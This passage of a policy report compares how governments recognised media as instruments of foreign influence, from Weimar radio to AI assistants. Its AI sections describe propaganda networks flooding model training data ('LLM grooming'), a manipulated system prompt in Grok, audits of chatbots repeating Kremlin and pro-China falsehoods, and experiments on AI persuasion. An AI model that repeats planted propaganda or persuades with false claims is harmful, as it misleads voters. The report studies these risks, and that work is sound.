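In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that lawmakers tend to marvel at a technology, then fear it, then regulate too soon. One of his examples is the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers who broke into sensitive networks and in 1996 extended to almost any computer on the internet. His history is mostly about domestic scares, over magazines and lifts among other things. It describes the Soviet Union's reaction to satellites well enough, but not Congress's reaction to foreign accounts on Facebook, since Congress has still passed no general rule against them.

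The speed of technology also cannot explain why two governments that encountered the same platforms at the same time reacted seven years apart. Collingridge's point that a technology becomes harder to control once it is widely used explains the gap better. China blocked Facebook and Twitter when few Chinese people used them. Congress acted against TikTok when the app had some 170 million American users, and President Trump then declined to enforce the law.

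### Fear of foreign information, and ownership of the medium

Governments that rule by controlling information have more to lose when a foreign channel opens, and they already employ censors who look for such channels. They are therefore likely to object first, as the Soviet Union did to satellites and China did to satellite dishes and social platforms.

*The Political Effects of Social Media Platforms on Different Regime Types* (2021) argues that American platforms destabilise weak authoritarian regimes but intensify strong ones. If so, a strong authoritarian government has reason to want platforms of its own, and China did let Sina open Weibo within weeks of blocking Twitter.

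Britain in 1930 is a problem for this explanation. Its people could buy communist newspapers, yet its foreign secretary protested within days of a talk broadcast in English from Moscow, because opposition MPs pressed him about it. Dictatorships lack that kind of pressure. However, Nazi Germany jammed foreign stations, which Britain refused to do. Fear of the public seems to be a better predictor of which remedy a government chooses than of when it first complains. Russia is an exception even to this, because it campaigned at the UN against hostile information but left Facebook open to Russians until 2022.

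A state whose companies or broadcasters lead a medium gains trade and influence from it, and any restrictions would affect its own firms first. Its officials should therefore be slower to see a threat than those of countries that mostly receive the medium.

The events of June 2009 closely fit this explanation. An American official asked Twitter to stay online for Iranians, and the next day China, Russia and their partners signed an agreement that listed harmful information from abroad as a threat. The US government did not clearly complain about foreign campaigns on social media until seven and a half years later.

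TikTok is a better test because it allows a comparison within one country. Facebook had ranked its users' feeds since 2006 without any US administration calling the ranking a foreign danger. The president issued an order against TikTok two years after its American relaunch. The two companies operated under the same constitution and ran the same general type of software, but TikTok had a Chinese owner.

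The Soviet Union is the strongest evidence against this explanation. It was a leading space power and planned its own direct-broadcast system, yet it led the campaign against satellite television, presumably because it expected to lose more from foreign programmes than it could gain from sending its own. Russia later found American platforms useful without owning any. What a government expects to gain or lose from a medium may therefore matter more than who owns it. The history of radio gives this some support. Tworek (2015), in *The Savior of the Nation*, found that American, British and German radio policies developed in surprisingly similar ways in the 1920s and diverged in the 1930s, partly because radio had a different place in each country's international ambitions.

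### Shocks and speech law

Legislators have little time and many warnings to consider. In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of officials and the public to a problem at the same time. John Kingdon introduced the idea in the 1980s, and Thomas Birkland developed it in the 1990s. If only such events move a problem up the agenda, governments can be expected to recognize problems only after disasters.

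Governments have often acted after a disaster. Colin Powell raised Al Jazeera's coverage with the emir of Qatar 22 days after the attacks of September 2001, and China blocked Facebook after the Urumqi riots. China first limited foreign satellite programmes in May 1990, eleven months after the Tiananmen Square killings. But no disaster preceded the Soviet objection of 1962 or the British protest of 1930.

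It is easy to find an alarming event shortly before almost any decision. A fair test of whether shocks prompt governments to act would list the shocks first, then count how many led to action. The 2014 hoax about a chemical leak in Louisiana would be on that list, and it led to no federal complaint.

The European Union banned RT five days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Vériter (2025), in *The collective securitisation of 'disinformation' and the EU's ban on Russia Today*, used interviews to trace the decision and found that a decade of earlier policy, led by the Baltic states and the European Commission, had shaped it. The invasion explains the date of the ban much better than its content. The United States did not ban the channel after the invasion.

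Free-speech law could explain why a government sees a threat but does nothing binding about it. A constitution that protects speech may also protect people's right to receive it from abroad, and officials who expect the courts to strike down a restriction may only complain. US officials have a precedent in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a 1962 law requiring the Post Office to hold communist propaganda mailed from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

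Germany has no equivalent of the First Amendment (*Is Germany Overstepping With Its Online Hate Speech Law*, The New Republic). A 2017 German law required large platforms to remove flagged illegal posts within 24 hours or face fines of up to €50 million, according to Tworek's *A Lesson From 1930s Germany* (2019). An American legislature could hardly have passed such a law, but it targeted hate speech, so it does not show that Germany had recognized information technologies as instruments of foreign influence.

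The TikTok case is the main evidence against this explanation. Congress passed a binding law and the courts upheld it, although the Supreme Court relied only on concerns about TikTok's data collection. Speech law may have affected the legal justification for the law more than the outcome.

Some of the restraint credited to the courts came from politics. Britain refused to jam Moscow's broadcasts in 1935, although no constitutional rule prohibited it. In the United States, the journalist Jacob Siegel (2023) told a Senate committee that the government's work against disinformation aimed at "total control over the internet". The Trump administration later closed the offices doing this work, although no court had ordered it to.

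The law professor Tim Wu links speech law to the pacing problem. By Salvador's account, Wu argues that First Amendment law is based on the assumptions that few people can speak to a mass audience, that listeners are open to persuasion and that the government is the main threat to speech. If those assumptions no longer hold, American speech law has itself fallen behind technology.

### The five explanations against the record

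| Explanation and prediction | Radio | Satellite television | Social platforms | Recommender systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology outruns law: all governments are late | Mixed: Britain objected 8 years after first service, but 8 days after a dated hostile talk | Fails: the Soviet Union objected 14 years before its first service | Fits the United States (10 years), but not China (under 3) | Fits ranked feeds in general (14 years in the United States), but not TikTok (2 years) |
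| Fear of the public: censoring governments object first | Fails: Britain objected quickly | Fits the Soviet Union and China | Fits China, but not Russia | Mixed: the EU objected in 2018, but China made a binding rule seven months before the EU did |
| Ownership: the leading state is slow | Unclear: Moscow led foreign broadcasting, but little is known of its own fears | Fits the United States, but not the Soviet Union | Fits: the United States was slower than China and the EU | Fits: the United States acted against TikTok and not Facebook |
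| Shock: objections follow a disaster | Fails: none preceded Britain's protest | Fits the United States in 2001, but not the Soviet Union in 1962 | Fits China in 2009 and the United States after the 2016 election | Fails: American and EU objections came before Romania's annulled vote |
| Speech law: democracies object but make no binding rule | Mixed: the United States had no rule on foreign broadcasts by 1941, but Britain also refused to jam | Fits: the United States has no rule on foreign satellite television | Fits: the EU has a general rule and the United States has none | Fails: Congress legislated against TikTok in 2024 |

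Ownership explains the differences best, provided it includes what a government expects to gain from a medium as well as what its companies own. Speech law helps to explain why the United States has objected to foreign campaigns on social platforms since 2017 without making a general rule, but the TikTok law shows that speech law does not block every restriction. Shocks explain the timing of some decisions. Fear of the public explains the early Soviet and Chinese moves, but not the British one. The pacing problem does not explain why governments differ, and the only part of it that holds up is Collingridge's point that technologies become harder to control over time.

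These conclusions are provisional because four technologies and a handful of governments are too few to distinguish clearly between five explanations. The United States was both the leading owner of platforms and the country with the strongest legal protections for speech, so either could explain its slowness between 2009 and 2017. Only the TikTok case clearly separates the two, and it supports the ownership explanation.

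### Whether a threat exists before someone declares it

All five explanations assume there was a threat for governments to notice. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde questioned that assumption in *Security* (1998), the main statement of securitisation theory. They argue that a subject becomes a security issue when someone with authority declares that it endangers the survival of something valued, such as the state or the nation, and an audience accepts the declaration. Acceptance allows measures that ordinary politics would rule out. On this view, calling something a threat is an act, like making a promise, as well as a description. A leader who makes the claim but persuades nobody has made only a "securitising move".

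Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, applied securitization theory to computers. They argue that a network's security matters politically because of its connection to the state, society, the nation or the economy. American officials made a similar connection when they described TikTok's ranking of videos as a danger to the country's public debate.

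The marks of recognition fit the theory fairly well. A first official objection is a claim, and a standing body or binding rule is evidence that others accepted it. The Soviet Union made its claim about satellites in 1962 but never persuaded the main Western governments. The EU has had more success with disinformation. Lamoso‐González (2025) examines how its diplomatic service reframed misinformation as "Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference", a term that defines the problem as foreign. In a Eurobarometer survey reported by Euronews' *Is EU democracy under pressure* (2026), such manipulation ranked as the second most serious challenge to democracy in the EU, though experts advised interpreting the result with caution.

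A government's lag can be measured even if a threat exists only once someone successfully declares it, with nothing to recognise beforehand. The lag starts from an event that does not depend on any declaration. The Internet Research Agency, for example, set up its American department in April 2014, whatever Washington called it at the time. The length of a lag does not by itself show how far a government was in error.

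The theory also recognizes that a government can later withdraw its recognition, which a lag doesn't capture because it measures only the time until recognition. The United States partly withdrew its recognition when it closed its offices in 2025. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde would not automatically call that a failure, since they generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics because emergency measures escape normal debate.

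### Weimar Germany's early control of radio

A short lag in the table is not necessarily good. Germany's Weimar Republic, the democracy that lasted from 1919 to 1933, had one of the shortest lags for radio.

Regular broadcasting began in Germany in October 1923. The state postal company and private investors set up nine regional stations, and during the parliamentary campaign of May 1924 the news agency Dradag gave five parties 15 minutes of airtime each. Radio then had only 16,000 subscribers. The interior minister, Karl Jarres, argued for regulation that year because he feared uncontrolled political broadcasts would sway the masses. The government took a majority stake in Dradag and required its editors to follow official positions. In 1926 it banned all political content.

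Germany therefore took one year from first service to a minister's objection and three years to a binding rule, compared with eight and fifteen for Britain. This count is generous because Jarres and his colleagues mostly feared agitators at home. But they did fear radio's influence, and they acted years before a quarter of German households had a set.

Hans Bredow, the official in charge of radio, wanted it to unite a divided country through education and entertainment. Tworek recounts that he believed closer state supervision would help save the republic. For a while the policy worked. The government dropped its own ban in 1929 to campaign against a nationalist referendum on war reparations, and its radio news then held down the Nazi vote in 1930.

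The cabinet of Franz von Papen, a national conservative, took the last step towards full state control. In July 1932 it issued guidelines that required radio to uphold Christian belief and shape listeners' "political thinking and will", according to the text in Fischer's *Government Guidelines for Radio Broadcasters* (1932). That November it nationalised the regional companies. Commissioners monitored all broadcasts, and ministers had a daily slot for their own messages. Papen did not share Bredow's aims, so state control was only partly an unintended result of democrats' good intentions.

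Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and Bredow resigned the next day. Hitler spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks from 1 February. Adena and colleagues counted 28 appearances by Nazi officials in that campaign, compared with 4 in all the years since 1923. The Nazis gave their coalition partner some airtime and the other parties none.

The Nazis would probably have taken over private radio stations too, since they had closed the independent newspapers by the summer of 1933. But closing the newspapers took months, and the last election with any real competition was on 5 March. Because the state owned the radio stations, the Nazis controlled them in time for that election. State control of radio, which had cost them votes in 1930, now gained them some.

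Public control does not always end this way. Britain's BBC was also a public monopoly, but no government comparable to Hitler's ever inherited it. An early response can do harm, as it did in Germany, if it creates a power that a later government can misuse.

Collingridge addressed this risk in his answer to his own dilemma. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted societies to keep their options open and prefer decisions they could easily correct. The Weimar government could easily reverse its ban on political broadcasts, and did so in 1929 when it wanted to campaign on air. State ownership could not be undone so easily, since nobody could have rebuilt independent stations in the five weeks before the vote.

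## AI assistants: the scrutiny they already face

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China had binding rules for services like it within eight months, and the EU had them within nineteen. By November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives had spent seven months investigating why American firms were building on Chinese models. Few earlier media drew official attention so quickly, but much of that attention had nothing to do with influence.

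### Four separate worries

A developer builds an assistant in stages. It trains a model on an enormous body of text, trains it further on examples of the answers it prefers, and adds hidden instructions to the start of every conversation. A government with power over the developer could slant the model towards its own views at any stage. Changing the instructions takes little effort. In May 2025, Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

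Propagandists don't need control over a developer to spread their claims through its AI assistant. Many assistants search the web before answering questions about the news, and all of them are trained on text that other people have published. A propagandist who publishes enough text may reach assistant users who would never have visited the propagandist's site.

Officials also worry that an assistant could itself persuade people. Unlike a broadcast, which is the same for everyone, an assistant can answer a doubter's objections one by one for as long as the conversation lasts.

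The remaining worry is that what users tell assistants about their work, health and plans might leak, possibly to a foreign government. That would be closer to espionage than to influence, so the worry does not count as recognition here. Worry about leaks led to the earliest Western action against an assistant, on 31 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

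Propagandists also use assistants to write posts. American intelligence officials said in September 2024 that AI was speeding up foreign influence work but had not yet transformed it. Readers still see those posts on platforms, so this use belongs with the history of platforms.

### The first rules, and the rush against DeepSeek

China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and final rules in July, which took effect on 15 August. Services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate anything that incites people to subvert the state or split the country. Any service able to shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, a requirement carried over from the regulator's 2022 rules on recommender systems. Another article lets the regulator call for technical measures against services from abroad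 that break Chinese law. That article covers services such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not offer in mainland China.

That article is the best evidence that Beijing had foreign influence in mind. In February 2023 *China Daily*, a state newspaper, had also warned that ChatGPT could help Washington spread disinformation. But most of the rules bind Chinese companies and protect the party's control over what Chinese citizens read, as the recommender rules do.

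In May 2024, three weeks before the European elections, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to hand over documents on the AI features of its Bing search engine, including Copilot. It cited the risk of false answers and of automated manipulation that could mislead voters. The EU adopted its AI Act the following month. The act bans systems that use deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic" risks. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists harmful manipulation among those risks. None of these measures singles out foreign states, but neither does the Digital Services Act, which this report counts as a binding rule for social platforms.

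In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, and its app topped the download charts. Governments reacted within weeks. Italy's data protection authority restricted the app, its South Korean counterpart had new downloads suspended, and Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred it from official devices. The official reasons were overwhelmingly about data. Texas's governor, for instance, spoke of "data-harvesting" apps. So although this response looks like the fastest in this history, it is weak evidence that governments saw AI assistants as instruments of influence.

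US officials raised concerns about influence a little later. In April 2025 the House select committee on China reported that DeepSeek's chatbot covertly altered its answers to suit Communist Party propaganda. In June the Commerce Department reorganised its AI testing body as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose new duties included assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems. In July the White House told CAISI to test Chinese models for party talking points.

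CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek that autumn. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship, alongside security flaws, as a possible risk to American national security. On a set of politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as the American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The rates behind that ratio sound less alarming. The V3.1 model matched misleading party talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

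CAISI later computed a "CCP alignment score" for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had yet tested, it compared the model with American rivals on nine benchmarks, from cyber skills to mathematics, none of which measured political content.

On the same day in July 2025, President Trump issued another order, on "woke AI", which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order assumes that a model can push its users towards a political position, but the politics it targets are American, chiefly ideas about diversity, equity and inclusion. It treats slant as a danger but does not link it to a foreign state, so it does not count as recognition under the definition used here.

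Most of what election officials have done also concerns errors rather than foreign influence. In August 2024, five American state election chiefs complained to Elon Musk that Grok had given voters wrong ballot deadlines. Nobody suggested that a foreign power had caused the error.

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, came closer to treating AI assistants as instruments of influence in November 2025, when it warned the public that five Chinese assistants collected too much data and took Beijing's side on Taiwan's status. In June 2026, Estonia's government-sponsored language institute published a "Propaganda Resistance" benchmark, which scores and ranks dozens of models on whether they avoid taking positions on the subjects of Russia's strategic narratives, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026).

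### Chinese models inside American companies

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download, alter and run it. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese models, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

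The chairmen give their own examples of late reactions (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They recall that a House committee warned in 2012 about network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They describe a similar delay with Chinese drones. They think AI will be harder, since a model can be built into other products under a new name with nothing to show where it came from.

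The committees' evidence came partly from the companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery firm, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought replacing one of them would take six months. The committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, so data leakage is not their main complaint.

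Their main complaints are dependence and hacking. They argue that Beijing subsidises cheap models to bind foreign customers to them, and that the newest Chinese models can build working cyber attacks. They make the influence argument in one passage of the foreword, where they write that a company adopting a model also takes in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the companies' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. These illustrate the argument poorly, since it is hard to see how Beijing would benefit from bias in a task like taking inventory. The argument is stronger where a downloaded model answers open questions about the world.

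*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and a sign of anxiety over American technological dominance. Even so, the chairmen's report is an objection on the record, and a more considered one than the radio bill that Congressman Celler put forward alone in 1937.

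Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes another warning from that autumn, this one about theft. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese firms of systematically querying American models to copy their abilities, a practice called distillation.

### The Anthropic designation

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the American maker of the assistant Claude, as a supply-chain risk is harder to classify. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused these limits. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk,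 according to a November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government feared that a supplier could change how a tool behaves, or restrict it, while the armed forces were relying on it. That is a worry about control, although the word "influence" makes it sound like recognition of AI as an instrument of influence. Its nearest precedent in this history is the US Navy's refusal in 1919 to leave long-distance radio to a company it did not trust. The case could also support an argument about persuasion, since an officer who takes advice from a model can be swayed by whoever trained it. But Anthropic is an American firm and no foreign state was involved, so the case does not count as recognition.

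### Audits of assistants

The fear of outside propaganda centres on the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model built for European languages, cites estimates that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood the training data of language models, since few people read the sites. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". TildeOpen's developers removed the network's domains from its training data.

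The network's motive is less certain than the volume of material it publishes. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) dates the network's launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so its founders are very unlikely to have started it with chatbots in mind, though they may have found a use for them later.

The same article reported the result that made the network famous. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's claims about a third of the time.

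A peer-reviewed audit the next month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. It put 13 questions about Kremlin claims to four assistants, using four separate copies of each in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four cited the Pravda network, nearly all in reply to narrow questions on subjects that reputable outlets had not covered. The study takes this as evidence of "data voids", gaps in reliable information that propaganda fills by default. If the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of question.

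Two later audits looked at a wider range of claims. In July 2026 NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published that August, reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines and counted complete failures, where a chatbot did nothing to challenge the claim or where the only relevant links on the first page repeated it. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries that now appear above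 search results did worse than both.

That comparison is the most useful part of the study, because people who ask a chatbot about a rumour would otherwise have searched for it, and search results were never free of misinformation either.

The largest audit appeared in December 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro 2026) describes a system that automatically generates questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 per cent of answers to the propaganda-based questions aligned with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for questions based on ordinary news. When models presented the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time. Google's Gemini cited no Kremlin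 domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with them, so the ranking of the models depends on the measure.

Results for China are worse, especially in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten pro-China falsehoods. The chatbots repeated them in 24 per cent of answers in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. They repeated false claims about Taiwan more often than those about the West (35 per cent against 20), probably because few international outlets cover Taiwanese politics in detail. Mistral's French-made assistant answered in English that there was no credible evidence of a petition by millions of Taiwanese to impeach their president, but in Mandarin that there had been one, citing China's state news agency.

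Those answers can come from ordinary training data, without anyone planting them. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises a study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, of how state control of the media shapes what models learn. The study found that nearly a quarter of the material about Chinese leaders and institutions in a widely used training dataset overlapped substantially with state-coordinated wording. Commercial models also described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and the pattern held for other countries with little press freedom. The audits dated from 2023 and 2024, but a co-author has since reported on the site solomonmg that newer models reproduce state-media phrases from memory at substantially higher rates. American and European models therefore have a weaker form of the slant that worries governments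 in Chinese ones. Beijing built its media system to control its own citizens, and the effect on foreign models may be largely a by-product.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it on X within a day, before the platform suspended the account. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that specialises in fake whistleblowers. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several assistants whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim. So did Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, which cited sources that did not mention the accusation.

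In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that an assistant makes a falsehood more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and carries it to a much broader audience than any social media post could. Her point about authority is plausible, but no evidence yet supports the one about audience, because only Google and Microsoft know how many people asked. If 1 per cent of the video's viewers had asked one of the failing assistants, that would be 8,500 people, nearly all of whom had already seen the video. Brandt also thinks it unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting assistants or simply benefited from them.

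### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Answers or questions | What counted against the assistant | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | ten chatbots | repeating a Pravda network claim | about 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416 answers | supporting a Kremlin claim | 5% |
| ISD, 2025 | 300 questions in five languages | any Russian state-attributed content | 18% |
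| NPR, July 2026 | 180 answers from chatbots | anything short of a full debunking | about 25% |
| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 220 answers in each language | repeating a pro-China claim | 24% in English, 33% in Mandarin |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | nearly 90,000 answers | aligning with a Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

Most of the spread comes from the definition of failure. Of the 416 answers from Manchester and Bern, 5 per cent supported a false claim, 8 per cent cited the Pravda network, and 12 per cent did one or both. Only 4 answers, or 1 per cent, used a Pravda link to support a false claim. An auditor could report any of these as the failure rate. The figure from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research group, measures which sources were cited, so it includes answers that cited Russian state media to contradict it. FDD (2026), an American think tank,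 counted only citations in its own study because it held that no universal standard exists for judging bias.

Refusals cause similar trouble. In August 2026 NewsGuard found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for ten Western ones. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) attributes the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots declining to answer. Refusing to discuss Tibet is a kind of slant, but it does not give the user a falsehood. Western chatbots declined 31 per cent of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later, when they had access to the live web, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. An assistant that stops refusing will give more answers, both good and bad.

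The results also depend on the questions asked. ISD found Russian sources in almost a quarter of answers to malicious questions and in just over 10 per cent of answers to neutral ones. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard's first audit for using obscure prompts written to get past safety filters, and for mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites, which is a reason for some caution, though NPR's reporters checked the 2026 answers themselves and published their coding rules.

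Small samples make results less precise. NPR's 180 answers would have a margin of error of about 6 points if they were independent. But they cover only 15 narratives, and the margin would be about 22 points if all the answers about each narrative succeeded or failed together. Lin and Blachez report that DeepSeek failed 30 per cent of the time in English and 50 per cent in Mandarin, with each figure based on 20 answers. Greene and Shapiro (2026) criticise earlier work mainly for small samples and opaque questions in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*. Their own margin is under 1 point even if one counts only their 6,000 questions.

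Their result is still consistent with the Talarico case. They drew their questions from already documented propaganda, for which an assistant searching the web will often find a rebuttal, but a falsehood less than a day old has none. An average over thousands of established narratives therefore gives little idea of how an assistant will handle a new one in its first hours, which are the hours that matter just before an election.

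Apart from those that count citations, these audits all test claims that can be marked true or false. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) found that models which look neutral on factual tests can still lean towards one side of the Russia-Ukraine war in their framing, emotional tone and choice of place names. Anyone slanting a model with any care would probably do it this way, and the model would pass most of the tests in the table.

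### How far an assistant can move opinion

Two large sets of experiments, published on the same day in December 2025, directly measured how persuasive AI assistants are. In the *Nature* study, researchers randomly assigned voters to talk to an assistant that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. In the United States in 2024, the assistant arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the shift that earlier studies had found for campaign advertisements. The assistant arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. American voters may have moved least because they had already spent a year hearing about both candidates.

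The experiments in *Science* tested what makes an assistant persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it in a particular style of argument by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to what the researchers knew about the person added very little. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and their claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. A version that combined every advantage moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and nearly a third of its claims were false. In the conversations that the researchers followed up, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained after a month.

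In those results, personal data mattered least, contrary to the old fear of a machine that knows each voter's weaknesses. Extra training mattered more, and it is cheap enough that the researchers made a small, freely downloadable model about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's best. A state with modest means could do the same to influence people in other countries.

Another set of experiments, released in January 2026, tested whether AI assistants argue more persuasively for truth than for falsehood. About 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to raise belief in the theory.

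These effects are larger than any that researchers have found for the Internet Research Agency's posts, but the experimental conditions favored persuasion. Participants were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot that had been instructed to persuade them. A propagandist would first have to get people to talk to such a chatbot, and most people choose an assistant because it helps with their work or homework. The danger is greatest if a state controls an assistant that people already use for other things, so ownership matters. No public evidence shows that any government has instructed a popular assistant to persuade foreign users to adopt a position.

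### Lags since ChatGPT

The table counts from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 for all three governments, although the service never opened officially in China.

| Government | First official objection | Standing body | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | no clear date | existing regulator | 7½ months (July 2023) |
| EU | 1½ years (May 2024) | about 1 year (AI Office, early 2024) | 1½ years (June 2024) |
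| United States | nearly 2½ years (April 2025) | 2½ years (CAISI's new duties, June 2025) | none on grounds of influence |

The European objection dates from June 2023 if one counts a speech by Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, who asked Microsoft and Google to stop malicious actors from using their chatbots to generate disinformation. She was talking about assistants as writing tools. The EU's AI Office and its centre for algorithms both deal with every kind of risk. CAISI is mainly a testing laboratory, and influence is one of its several duties.

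The American figure falls to about three months if counted from DeepSeek's success in January 2025. For more than two years, the US government did not call ChatGPT a channel for foreign influence, but it objected to DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, almost at once. The pattern was similar with Facebook and TikTok. The audits suggest that this distinction between American and Chinese products is too simple, since American assistants also repeat Russian and Chinese falsehoods.

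Every government looks prompt if the delay is measured from wide reach. According to Pew's surveys, 23 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT in early 2024 and 34 per cent in mid-2025, so the first American objection came about a year after the share passed a quarter. China's rules came nearly two years before a quarter of its people used such tools. The remaining start date, first hostile use, has not been established. The two candidates are the Pravda network and the Talarico video, but no one has shown that the propagandists in either case were aiming at the assistants.

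## Forecasting further scrutiny of AI assistants

Reference-class forecasting is predicting a case from the record of similar ones, ignoring the details that make it look special. For AI assistants, this would mean counting forward from ChatGPT's release by the lags seen for radio, satellite television, social platforms and recommender systems.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps for forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of past cases broad enough to yield statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new case, works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and places the new case within that distribution.

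The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated the method with a failure of his own. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on, took eight years and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used. Kahneman admits in the McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's informal survey did not meet scientific standards, but it was much closer to the actual time than anyone's guess.

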